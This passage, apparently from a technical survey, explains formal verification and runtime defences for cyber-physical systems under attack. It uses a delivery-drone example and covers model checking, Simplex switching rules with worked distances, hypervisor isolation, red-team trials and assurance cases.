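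To repair the model for the first five requirements, the researchers changed two labels. They relabelled the connection to the van from "untrusted" to "trusted", and the delivery planner from bought-in to in-house software. CRV then proved the requirements, but it could not check whether the new labels were accurate. The proof shows that the connection and the planner belong in the trusted base, so somebody still has to protect them.

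The revised design enforces the off-limits requirement with a monitor that checks the planner's commands, so the requirement holds whatever commands the planner sends. This is an improvement because the trusted base now includes a small monitor instead of a complicated planner.

CRV also searches for the smallest set of parts that an attacker must control to violate a requirement. For the corridor in the running example, that set contains only the camera. When CRV proves a requirement, it lists the components whose contracts the proof used, so developers know which ones need the most care.

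CRV handles only safety properties. It can check that something happens by a deadline, because a timer in the model turns the deadline into a statement about the present moment, but it cannot check that something eventually happens when there is no deadline. CRV may also return "unknown" when the search runs out of time, and a designer should treat this as a failed check until somebody resolves it.

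In English, the off-limits requirement is that the drone must never release a parcel in an off-limits location. But the formula refers to the delivery location stored in the software, not the drone's actual position. If false satellite signals led the drone over a school, it could release its parcel there and still satisfy the formula.

### The strongest attack in a class

An arbitrary component represents the strongest attacker that can control that component's output. This can be too pessimistic, because an attacker may have access only briefly. *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2016) classifies attacks by which devices an attacker can read or overwrite, and when. It describes the machine and the attack in a process calculus, a mathematical notation for programs that run at the same time.

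A system tolerates an attack A if

Sys ∥ A ⊑ Sys

The left side is the system running together with the attack. The symbol ⊑ means that everything an observer could see on the left could also happen on the right. An observer can see messages, the passing of time, violations of safety conditions and a complete halt.

Each class C of attacks has a strongest attack, Top(C). Lanotte and colleagues prove that a system that tolerates Top(C) tolerates every attack in the class, so one proof covers them all. If the system does not tolerate Top(C), the period in which Top(C) has visible effects still limits the period in which any attack in the class can have them, and the damage from Top(C) is an upper bound on the damage from the others.

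Some attacker classes cannot be ranked against each other by strength. An attacker who can falsify satellite positions all day is stronger than one who can do so for a minute, but neither is stronger or weaker than an attacker who controls only the camera. The drone needs a separate check for each.

#### One lost command

The paper's example is an engine with one temperature sensor and one cooling system. In each time unit the engine warms by 1 degree, or cools by 1 degree if the cooling is on, with an uncertainty of 0.4. The sensor can be wrong by 0.1. When it reads more than 10 degrees, the controller switches on the cooling for five units. The engine becomes unsafe after five consecutive units above 9.9 degrees.

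Lanotte and colleagues prove that, without an attack, the engine is never hotter than 11.5 degrees when the cooling starts. This limit follows because the engine was at most 10.1 degrees one time unit earlier, when the sensor had not yet triggered the cooling, and it can warm by at most 1.4 degrees in one time unit.

Suppose an attacker intercepts a single command to switch the cooling on. The engine is already above 9.9 degrees and keeps warming. The controller waits five time units before it triggers the intrusion detector's temperature check, and by then the engine is unsafe. The detector raises an alarm and signals the controller to keep cooling. The controller responds by waiting another five time units without repeating the command, so the cooling never starts. Between 28 and 67 time units after the attack, the temperature passes 50 degrees and the system halts.

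The attack lasted one time unit, but its effects are permanent. A designer who limited the attack model to brief attacks and expected brief effects would have missed this. Resending the command at every check fixes the problem.

This definition of tolerance is too strict for a system with degraded modes. If the drone detects false positions and lands, an observer sees behaviour that would not have occurred without the attack, so by this definition the drone does not tolerate the attack. Designers could instead compare the attacked drone with a specification that includes the permitted degraded behaviour. Checking the strongest attack should still cover the weaker ones, provided it can produce every trace that they can.

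The engine has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. The researchers proved their results by hand and simulated most of the attacks, so the example is little evidence of how well the method would work on a whole vehicle.

### A controller built from two specifications

The checks so far test an existing design. Synthesis can also produce a controller that follows one specification before an attack and another afterwards. Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* for machines they model as a finite set of states and events. A supervisor watches the events and keeps the machine out of unsafe states by forbidding certain events. The attacker can re-enable some of the forbidden events.

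To keep the machine safe, some earlier methods restricted it even when nobody was attacking, and others stopped it after an attack. Still others kept it running but assumed that the attacker lost access once detected, or that a fallback controller was immune to attack. Oliveira and colleagues leave normal operation unrestricted and assume that the attacker still has access after detection.

After detection, the supervisor has to bring the machine into a "robust region", a set of states in which none of the attacker's events is possible. The route must meet four conditions:

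1. It ends in the robust region.
2. It passes through no unsafe state and no state where the attacker could act again.
3. No sequence of events outside the supervisor's control can carry the machine from the route into such a state.
4. If an uncontrolled event diverts the machine, another route that meets the same conditions starts from there.

Suppose two latches hold the drone's parcel, and an attacker can open the outer one by radio but not the inner one. Once the outer latch is open, the attacker cannot open it again, so flying home with the inner latch closed is robust. If a spring closes the outer latch after ten seconds, the attacker can open it again during the flight. The drone is then recoverable only if it can land within those ten seconds.

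The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a recovery, so if they are not met, the system cannot be guaranteed to reach the chosen region safely after every attack. The method is applied to a small example with one vulnerable event, two unsafe states and a robust region of three states, and to a manufacturing system.

The designers must supply the robust region themselves. The method also assumes that the supervisor detects the attack as soon as the forbidden event occurs. Immediate detection is plausible for a latch with its own sensor, but not for a false position that looks correct.

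### Can the system be defended at all?

If a design fails a check, the designers need to know whether a better controller would help. Hsain and Almuhammadi answer this for computer networks with the game described earlier, in which the defender must satisfy one specification and a second limits the attacker's actions. Their method produces a certificate that a defence exists or that none can exist.

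The test network has five hosts, including a database and its backup. The attacker starts on one host, can spread along the links, and can take at most two destructive actions. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect and repair hosts. The attacker must never hold or disable both the database and the backup at the same time, and at least three hosts must stay in operation.

The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 violate the requirements. Working backwards removes another 26,270, leaving a winning region of 23,730. The starting position is in this region, so the network is defensible. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They also trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the winning region and measured the average share of hosts that stayed clean.

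| Version | Winning positions | Hosts clean on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| Many more links | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| Unlimited destructive actions | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts must stay in operation | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| One bypass link removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

All five versions are defensible. The network with many more links and the one without the bypass have winning regions of almost the same size, but the first keeps less than a quarter of its hosts clean and the second keeps four fifths. The certificate covers only what the specification requires, so designers who care about clean hosts have to measure them separately or write them into the specification.

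The positive certificates also assume that both players see everything, even though the model allows a host to be compromised without the defender's knowledge. The defender's winning strategy may therefore isolate a host that a real defender would believe to be clean. The drone has the same problem when both of its position sources are false, because its controller sees only the readings. Negative certificates do not have this problem, since a defender who cannot win with full information cannot win with less.

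The size of the system also limits checking. Each additional host has five possible conditions, so it multiplies the number of positions by five. With the same requirements, ten hosts would give about 470 million positions and fifteen about 1.5 trillion.

### What the model leaves out

A proof about a model applies to the machine only as far as the model is accurate. For example, the engine's safety proof assumes that cooling removes at least 0.6 degrees per time unit. If a clogged radiator reduces this to 0.2, an engine that starts at 11.5 degrees is still at 10.5 after five units. The engine has then become unsafe without any attack, even though the proof contains no mistake.

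An attack can also have side effects that the model's outputs don't represent. CRV's artificial attacker changes what a component sends, but a real compromised receiver might draw so much current that the flight controller restarts, or fill a shared data cable with so many messages that the camera's readings arrive late.

The model lets the receiver report any position, but only as a value of the correct type. A real receiver can also send a malformed message that exploits a flaw in the flight controller's software and takes over the controller. The model checker does not check for this attack, so its proof depends on a separate argument that the flight controller rejects malformed messages.

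### Learned components

The drone's camera software probably contains a neural network, and nobody can write a short contract known to be true of that network. Verification tools for neural networks can prove that every input in a specified range produces an output in a specified range, but two things limit their use.

One obstacle to checking a neural network is its size. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a value or output zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and networks that process images are usually much larger. Tools avoid trying every combination by calculating bounds that cover many at once. These bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer, until they are too loose to show whether the requirement holds.

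Somebody also has to state the requirement in terms of the network's inputs. An engineer can require that the estimated position change by less than 1 m if no pixel changes by more than 1%, but "the position is correct whenever the terrain is recognisable" is much harder to specify because no formula defines recognisable terrain in pixels. A proof of the first requirement does not show how the network will behave when there is snow or printed terrain on the ground.

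Designers can avoid the problem by treating the network as a compromised component. If the drone meets its requirements whatever the network outputs, nobody has to verify the network. This works for a network that plans routes, because a simple monitor can reject any route that leaves the corridor, but not for the camera in degraded navigation, when the drone has no other source of position. In that mode designers have to rely on tests, and their guarantee that the drone stays in the corridor is no stronger than those tests.

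### Attacking the real machine

In fault injection, engineers feed false values into real hardware or a detailed simulation. Traces from a model checker are a good source of these tests because each one lists what the attacker sends and how the design should respond. If the system responds differently, the model is wrong.

Suppose the engineers feed the drone a false satellite position and find that the drone takes 1.4 seconds to switch modes instead of 1. At a sideways speed of 5 m/s, the extra 0.4 seconds adds 2 m, which raises the earlier figure for the transition from 16.5 m to 18.5 m. The drone still stays in its corridor, but the 17 m bound was false, and the designers have to correct it wherever they used it, including in the assurance case (the structured safety argument they show to a regulator).

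Fault injection tests the effects that engineers have thought of. A red team looks for others, as in the HACMS trials on military vehicles described in the next section. It may find a malformed message or a shared cable that the model left out. A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the team's time and access and whether it could read the source code.

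When a red team gets in, the designers should fix the flaw and also correct the model. If a malformed message gave the team control of the flight controller, they can mark the flight controller as vulnerable in the model and run the check again. The check takes about 30 seconds on a model the size of the one Larraz and colleagues used, and it shows which guarantees would fail if somebody found another flaw of the same kind.

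## Enforcing the specification while the system runs

Some flaws will get past every pre-flight check, and an attacker may be the first to find one. The remaining defence is software that checks the drone's behaviour against its specification during flight and takes control away from any component that violates it.

### A specification that runs beside the program

In ARMET, the defence system from the first section, the specification is a program. Khan and colleagues divide an application into components and state for each one what must be true of its inputs and outputs, and what must hold throughout. Small probes report whenever the application enters or leaves a component. The monitor checks the input conditions on entry and the output conditions on exit, and raises an alarm at any event the specification does not allow at that point.

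A component can have more than one behaviour model. Its normal model contains the conditions above, while its compromised model has no output conditions and so fits any output. When the monitor finds a mismatch, ARMET suspends the application and starts a diagnosis, which searches for a combination of models, one per component, that would have produced the observed behaviour. Designers can also list expected attack types and their probabilities to help identify the cause.

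The paper's example is a water tank. A sensor measures the water level, a controller compares it with the desired level, and a pump adds or removes water. The controller's command is the sum of three terms, one of which depends on how fast the error is changing:

derivative term = Kd × (new error − old error) / time step

The same formula is the output condition in the component's normal model. Suppose Kd is 2 and the error falls from 5 cm to 4 cm in one second, so the term should be −2. If an attacker has changed Kd to 20, the controller calculates −20 and the monitor raises an alarm. This works only if the monitor has its own copy of Kd, because a monitor that read the altered value from the controller's memory would also calculate −20 and raise no alarm.

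A falsified level sensor is harder to catch. If the sensor always reads too low, the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows, without violating any of the conditions on its output. The specification therefore includes a model of the tank and pump to calculate what the level should be. If the model predicts 62 cm and the sensor reports 50 cm, something is wrong. But no such model is exact, so the monitor has to tolerate some difference, and an attacker can try to keep the false readings just within that limit.

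#### What the proofs establish

Khan and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the absence of false alarms and "completeness" to mean the detection of every departure from the specification. Their theorems for both properties assume that the program starts in a safe state and satisfies the specification when nothing interferes with it.

Both properties are relative to the specification, so the tank can overflow without an alarm if its program and its specification both allow a desired level above the rim. The paper warns that weak output conditions may allow undesired behaviour.

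The proofs are also incomplete. The paper writes out only one case, states that the others follow in the same way, and leaves machine checking to future work. The completeness proof relies on a lemma that a program whose state differs from the specification's is never in normal mode. This lemma is most of what the theorem claims, but the paper doesn't prove it.

ARMET suspends the application after an alarm. That may be acceptable for a water tank, but a drone falls if its flight software stops, so something else has to take over.

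### A backup controller and a switching rule

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, provides a replacement. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

- The main controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network or any other software that performs well but that nobody can verify.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. It may only be able to brake and hover.
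- The monitor decides which of the two controls the machine.

The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. A drone that is 1 m from a forbidden area and flying towards it at 15 m/s has not yet broken any rule, but it is outside the recoverable region because no controller could stop it in time.

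At every check, the monitor gives control to the backup controller unless every command the main controller could issue before the next check would keep the drone inside the recoverable region. If the main controller stays in charge, the drone will therefore still be recoverable at the next check, when the monitor can decide again. A drone that starts inside the region never leaves it.

### How far from the boundary the drone must switch

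Suppose the drone is flying at 15 m/s straight towards the edge of an airport. The worst the main controller can do is accelerate towards the airport at 3 m/s², the most that the motors allow. The backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². If v is the current speed, a the worst acceleration, b the braking rate and T the time between checks, the monitor must switch at a distance of

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

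The first two terms are the distance the drone covers before the next check. The last is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then.

| Time between checks | Distance before the next check | Speed by then | Braking distance | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 15.3 m/s | 23.4 m | 24.9 m |
| 1 s | 16.5 m | 18 m/s | 32.4 m | 48.9 m |

Braking from 15 m/s takes 22.5 m with no delay. Checking ten times a second adds 2.4 m, and checking once a second adds 26.4 m.

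Suppose a check finds the drone 25 m from the airport and leaves the main controller in charge. The main controller immediately accelerates as hard as it can. A tenth of a second later, the drone is 23.49 m away and flying at 15.3 m/s. The backup controller takes over and stops the drone in 23.41 m, 8 cm short of the boundary.

A monitor that checked only the drone's current state would intervene too late. At 22.6 m the drone can still stop before the boundary, so the monitor would leave the main controller in charge. After another tenth of a second of full acceleration, the drone would overshoot the boundary by 2.3 m.

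In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) took this shortcut with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright. Their monitor switches once the pendulum has left the estimated recoverable region. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires a prediction one step ahead. They omitted it because computing time was limited, the estimated region was much smaller than the real one, and the pendulum never became unrecoverable before the switch in their experiments. Those reasons are fair if the main controller is merely unreliable, but an attacker would search for a single command that makes the pendulum unrecoverable.

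#### Checking only the proposed command

The monitor can switch later if it checks each command before it reaches the motors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a robot meant to deliver parcels along pavements. Its monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the robot and allows the command if a backup controller could recover from there.

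If the drone's main controller proposes to hold its speed, the monitor can let the drone continue until it is 24 m from the airport instead of 24.9 m. With one check per second, this distance falls from 48.9 m to 37.5 m. But the monitor must then make sure that the motors carry out exactly the command it checked, for the whole period between checks.

Jäger and colleagues also review two alternatives to switching controllers completely. A safety filter alters the proposed command as little as possible. At 24.5 m from the airport, for example, it could reduce an acceleration of 3 m/s² to about 1.6 m/s² and otherwise leave the main controller in charge. Near a boundary, a filter may switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. For some machines, the calculation may also not finish in time. Blending takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. This avoids sudden changes,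 but if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the commands can cancel out and the vehicle can hit the tree.

### Why the rule holds against a hostile controller

The 24.9 m figure covers every command the motors can carry out, so it applies whether the main controller works correctly, has a bug, or has been replaced by an attacker. An attacker may know the rule exactly and still be unable to get the drone across the boundary.

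The protection covers only the requirements that define the recoverable region. Inside that region, a hostile controller can still deliver the parcel to the wrong address or circle without delivering it. A realistic region also has to account for height, descent speed and the sides of the corridor.

The argument fails if the main controller can affect anything the calculation relies on. The table shows what has to be isolated and how Nesti and colleagues isolated it on the pendulum and a small four-wheeled rover. In both machines, the two controllers share one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides the chip into a "rich" side for the neural network and a "safe" side for the monitor and backup controller.

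| What must be isolated | What a hostile controller could otherwise do | How the two machines isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the motors | Send commands without passing the monitor | Only the safe side can reach the motors |
| Memory of the monitor and backup controller | Change the switching distance to zero | Each side has its own memory; they exchange data through fixed channels |
| Processor time | Delay the next check | Each side has its own processor cores, and the hypervisor limits interference through shared memory |
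| Sensors that the monitor uses | Report that the boundary is far away | Only the safe side reads the pendulum's angle sensors and the rover's laser scanner |

Processor time is easy to overlook because a main controller can delay a check by keeping the processor busy, without changing any data. Suppose the check at 25 m passes and the next one comes after 1 second instead of 0.1. By then the drone is 8.5 m from the airport and flying at 18 m/s, so even with full braking it crosses the boundary at more than 15 m/s.

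The physical limits also need protection. If 3 m/s² is a setting in the main controller's software, an attacker can raise it. It has to be a limit of the motors themselves, or of trusted software that controls them.

#### An attack on the rover

The rover drove along a corridor about 2 m wide while its monitor checked the distance to walls and obstacles every 0.1 seconds. The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds.

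To simulate an attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the neural network's speed command, raising its maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover swayed more than usual, but the zones limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course without stopping. They concede that this might not count as a proper cyberattack.

The rover experiment is also weak evidence about a hostile controller. The researchers tested the forward zones at close to the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, but they made the side zones smaller to avoid constant false stops. They justified this partly by saying that the network's output never exceeds 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not hit a wall in the reported run, but a controller that steered into one on purpose would have been a harder test.

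### The trusted base in practice

The guarantee depends on the software on the safe side, and some machines need more of it than others. The pendulum's safe side runs a small real-time operating system with 256 MB of memory and one processor core. The rover's safe side needed drivers for its laser scanner and motors, so Nesti and colleagues gave it Ubuntu Linux, the robot software framework ROS 2 and the manufacturers' ready-made drivers. They removed internet access and unneeded services, but the guarantee still depends on a large amount of code. They report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is intricate.

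The trusted base of both machines includes the hypervisor, the chip, and the code that reads the network's output, since a malformed message could exploit a flaw in that code. For the delivery drone, the designers might do better to put the monitor and backup controller on a separate small processor that drives the motors. This would add weight, but a flaw in the hypervisor could no longer give an attacker control of both sides at once.

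The pendulum's controller has to produce a command every 4 milliseconds, and the longest round trip from the safe side to the neural network and back took 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements. The monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh, so the backup controller can take over if an answer comes late.

#### The HACMS trials

The best-known tests of such isolation took place in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Engineers rebuilt the software of several military vehicles and used formal proofs for critical parts, including seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs from each other.

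In a trial on Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, the red team reportedly started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera and had six weeks to reach the flight controls. It reportedly crashed that part but got no further. These details come mainly from people involved in the programme, so they deserve some caution.

Starting the attackers inside the machine was the right test, because Simplex assumes that the main controller is already compromised. If the accounts are accurate, they support the claim that engineers can keep a compromised component away from a helicopter's flight controls. They don't show how the helicopter would have responded to false sensor readings, and another team with more time might have found a way through.

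#### Restarting from a clean copy

A machine without a second processor or a hypervisor can protect itself by restarting repeatedly. In a restart-based design, a timer that software cannot stop restarts the computer at intervals, and the computer loads a clean copy of its programs from read-only memory. The communication links stay off for a short time after each restart, so no attacker can get in. During this time, the clean software calculates how soon a hostile controller could push the machine out of the recoverable region. It sets the timer to restart the computer before then, and only afterwards turns the links back on.

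Relying on restarts requires a larger safety margin. If an attacker can control the drone for 1 second before the timer runs out, and the motors keep following the last command during a 0.5-second restart, T in the switching formula is 1.5 seconds. A drone flying towards the airport at 15 m/s must then keep at least 63.9 m away, compared with 24.9 m with a separate monitor that checks ten times a second. Restarts therefore suit systems that take a long time to become unsafe, such as the heating in a large building.

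A restart removes the attacker's program from memory but does not repair the flaw that let it in, so the attacker can return after every restart. Restarts are less urgent when combined with Simplex, because the backup controller can fly the drone while the main computer reloads. Nesti and colleagues say that their hypervisor can shut down a compromised side and restore it from a trusted backup, but they did not test this.

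### When the learned part is perception

The drone's rule depends on the monitor having the correct location of the boundary. A driverless car has to detect obstacles, usually with a neural network. If the monitor relies on the same network, it will miss any obstacle the network misses.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers as *Synergistic Simplex*, gives the monitor a detector of its own. It uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm whose limits the designers can calculate. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

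y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. An obstacle 0.7 m high is then certain to show up within 50 m. If the car takes a measurement every half second and brakes at 5 m/s², it can safely drive at a steady 20 m/s, because it covers 10 m before the next measurement and another 40 m while braking.

The detector registers objects without identifying them, and the monitor's only response is a full stop, so a car may stop for an object beside its lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce such stops by letting the monitor use one output of the neural network, the position of the lane markings. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

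They tested this in simulation with a parked obstacle that the neural network failed to notice, and ran each design ten times in each situation:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Collided in every run | Finished all 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 7 |

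Lane information made a large difference when the obstacle was beside the lane. When the obstacle was in the lane, the car stopped safely and stayed there under both Simplex designs. A second part of the design deals with this case. Before overriding the main controller, the monitor sends it information about the obstacle and lets it propose a new route. The driving network in these tests could not accept such information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part with different planning software in another simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 routes. They have not yet tested both parts together.

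#### What happens if the lane markings are false

Using the network's output puts part of the untrusted side into the trusted base. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee as long as the borrowed function and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. The original guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection. If lane detection fails as well, neither design guarantees safety, but the risks differ. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. When both functions are faulty, the probability of failure is

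- f₁ for Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the neural network alone

If all three are 0.5, these come to 50%, 62.5% and 75%.

The paper treats this as a minor drawback, which is reasonable if the two functions seldom fail together by accident. But in the tested car, one neural network produces both outputs. An attacker who controls it can hide a parked lorry and shift the lane markings so that the lorry appears to be in the next lane. The monitor's own detector still finds the lorry, but the monitor only eases off the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. The newer design therefore drives better when the network makes accidental errors, but it loses the property that makes Simplex useful against an attacker. The designers could recover much of that property by taking lane positions from a map stored in the trusted part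 of the system.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also propose Simplex as the last layer of defence for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. They recommend that these models not control the machine directly, and that a perception component report "unknown" instead of a guess when its assumptions fail. A monitor can then treat "unknown" as a reason to switch.

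### False readings mislead the monitor

An attacker can make the monitor fail without breaking any isolation by falsifying its sensor data. If the data place the drone 60 m from the airport when it is 20 m away, the monitor applies the rule correctly but switches too late. Bulusu notes that attackers can make a laser scanner report obstacles that don't exist or miss real ones. On the rover, a false obstacle would cause a needless stop and a missed one could cause a collision, even with a perfect hypervisor. Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all sensors work.

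If the error has a known limit, the monitor can add that limit to the switching distance. The earlier bounds on sensor error imply that the satellite position can be at most 7 m wrong before the alarm fires, provided the camera is uncompromised. If the same limit applies in the direction of flight, the drone must switch at 31.9 m instead of 24.9 m. The monitor must also allow for errors in speed, since a drone that flies at 16 m/s but measures 15 m/s needs about 3.3 m more distance. No switching distance is enough against an attacker who can falsify the camera without limit.

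Redundant sensors can provide the limit. Also under HACMS, a group at the University of Pennsylvania reportedly built a speed estimator for a ground robot that combined wheel sensors with satellite positioning, so that the robot's cruise control kept working when an attacker falsified one of the sensors. A monitor should use such an estimate rather than any single reading.

### Recoverable regions are smaller than they could be

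Nobody can calculate the exact recoverable region of most machines, so engineers use a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable. For the pendulum, this smaller region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions (two angles and two speeds), although the true region has a more complicated shape. When the pendulum is outside the ellipsoid but still inside the true region, the monitor takes control away from the main controller unnecessarily.

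Worst-case assumptions shrink the region further. Suppose the drone brakes at 5 m/s² in the strongest permitted tailwind but at 7 m/s² in calm air. In calm air, the monitor could wait to switch until the drone is 18.2 m from the airport, so a monitor that always assumes 5 m/s² switches 6.7 m earlier than necessary.

Jäger and colleagues reduce this waste by calculating many regions in advance. Their robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and how well a backup controller can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They divide the possible bends into ranges and prove a separate recoverable region for each. While driving, the monitor looks up the bends ahead and uses only the states that are recoverable for all of them, so on a gentle curve the robot doesn't have to satisfy the conditions for a sharp turn in the opposite direction.

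They also use several backup controllers, since one may easily recover from a state that another cannot. The main controller stays in charge as long as at least one backup could recover. The robot's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available.

The gain depends on knowing the conditions. If an attacker falsifies the wind measurement and the monitor uses the calm-day region, the drone may brake too late. The delivery robot estimates the bends from its planned path, so an attacker who can change the path after the check can also make its monitor use too large a region. Any information used to enlarge the region therefore belongs in the trusted base, and the monitor should return to the worst-case region when that information is missing.

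Returning control to the main controller raises a similar trade-off. To prevent rapid switching, the pendulum's monitor waits until the pole is well inside its region, where the index is a tenth of its value at the edge. Even if the main controller is hostile, handing back control does not risk crossing the boundary, because the monitor applies the same rule at the next check. But the attacker can provoke repeated takeovers and drain the battery, which is a reason to keep the drone's latch.

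### Some systems have no safe backup action

Braking to a hover keeps the drone out of the airport, but only while its battery lasts. The recoverable region must therefore include only states with enough energy to reach a landing site. Suppose the drone has 90 seconds of battery left and the nearest clear site is 72 seconds away. Every second that a hostile controller flies the drone away from the site uses one second of battery and adds one second to the return. The backup controller must take over within 9 seconds, even if the drone is far from any boundary.

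If the attacker also blocks the landing site, there may be no action left that satisfies every requirement. The switching rule cannot help then, because it depends on there being a region in which the drone can meet them all. Similarly, Perception Simplex guarantees that a car will not hit a stationary object, but not that the lorry behind will stop in time if the car stops in a motorway lane.

The designers can look for such gaps before the flight by calculating whether the backup controller could reach a landing site from each point on the route. Where it could not, they can add a landing site, increase the battery capacity or choose another route. If none of these is possible, they must use a weaker requirement there, such as the limit on descent speed, which gives the people below less protection than people elsewhere along the route.

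## Assurance arguments, standards and law

The drone's designers now have a bound, some proofs, a switching rule and test results, most of which depend on assumptions recorded elsewhere. A regulator deciding whether the drone may fly over a town needs to see how these fit together, and an assurance case is a document written to show this. Weimer, Sokolsky and colleagues, in *Towards Assurance Cases for Resilient Control Systems*, define it as documented evidence, arranged into a valid and convincing argument that a system has some critical property in a stated use and environment.

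An assurance case is structured as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, such as "the drone stays within 30 m of its route". Smaller claims sit below it, with an argument that together they establish the larger one. Each branch ends either in evidence, such as a proof or a test result, or in an assumption.

### A speed estimator for a ground robot

Weimer and colleagues built such a case for the University of Pennsylvania's speed estimator on LandShark, an electric ground vehicle. The vehicle's cruise control holds the speed an operator sets. An attacker may feed the sensors false signals from outside or alter messages on the vehicle's internal network. The top claim is that the error in the estimated speed stays bounded.

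The vehicle has three sources of speed readings, taken from its wheels and from satellite positioning. The estimator looks for the speed that explains the readings with the fewest falsified sensors:

minimise the number of sensors with non-zero entries in E, subject to |Y − φ(x, U) − E| ≤ Δ

Y contains the readings over several time steps, x is the speed, and U contains the motor commands. The function φ gives the readings expected from a vehicle with that speed and those commands. E is the falsification that the estimator attributes to each sensor, and Δ is the largest error each sensor makes without an attack.

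Suppose the ordinary error is at most 0.2 m/s and the sensors read 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 m/s. A true speed of about 2 m/s would mean that one sensor was falsified, while 5 m/s would mean that two were, so the estimator outputs a speed near 2 m/s.

To show that this works on the real vehicle, the assurance case follows a chain of models, from the one in the algorithm down to measurements on the hardware. Each step needs evidence that the conversion between models is sound and that the lower-level model is accurate. A separate branch of the case covers the software.

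| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The error is bounded if fewer than half the sensors are falsified | A published proof |
| The algorithm's step-by-step model matches a simple continuous model | A published derivation |
| The simple model behaves almost like a detailed one | Selection of the detailed model's dominant eigenvalues |
| The detailed model matches the vehicle | Physics, data sheets and laboratory measurements |
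| The solver's code solves the right problem | Wide use of the tool that generates it, and a review of the model |
| The code gets the right readings at the right times | A formal proof about the connecting software, and a review of the system's design |

In the laboratory, engineers lift the vehicle off its wheels, run a motor through its full range of currents, and record its speed at each one. The slope of the best-fit line gives the drivetrain's resistance, and the largest deviation from that line gives a limit on the model's error.

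Other branches are weaker. The case calls for a formal comparison between the detailed and simple models, but according to a footnote, nobody carried it out for this study. Wide use is also poor evidence of security against an attacker, because ordinary users find the bugs that ordinary inputs trigger. With a tree, a reviewer can easily point to the branch that needs work.

The top claim also leaves out the size of the bound, so it holds whether the error is limited to 0.1 m/s or 10 m/s.

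### When the assumption about the attacker is false

Weimer and colleagues assume in their assurance case that the vehicle drives on dry, almost level ground in an almost straight line, which an operator can check before a mission. They also make assumptions about the platform's sampling rates and delays, which engineers can measure. They assume that the attacker falsifies at most one of the three speed sensors at a time, but concede that there is no direct way to prove this.

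Their indirect support is that the readings come from separate programs and travel on separate channels of ROS, the robot software framework, so an attacker would find it harder to compromise several at once. This support is weak because their own attack model includes someone who can alter messages on the internal network, and ROS at the time let any program on the network publish to any channel.

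Suppose an attacker falsifies two of three speed sensors so that they read 5.0 and 5.1 m/s, while the third correctly reads 2.0 m/s. If the false readings also fit the motor commands, the estimator can account for all the data with a single falsified sensor. It therefore wrongly identifies the third sensor as falsified and reports about 5 m/s. If the attacker made the false readings too low instead, the cruise control could accelerate.

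Weimer and colleagues do not discuss what to do if this is discovered after the vehicle enters service, but the tree shows which parts of the argument still hold. The proof is still correct, the laboratory measurements still describe the vehicle, and the code still works as intended; only the top claim has lost its support. The estimate may still be accurate on most trips, but the operator no longer has a reason to rely on it, and any permission to drive that is based on the claim needs review.

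The failure can also affect the case for the whole vehicle, because the researchers intended their case to become one branch of it. If the argument about braking distances assumes a good speed estimate, it fails too. Adding two suitably redundant sensors could make the claim hold again when two sensors are falsified, but the engineers would have to show that an attacker could not compromise three.

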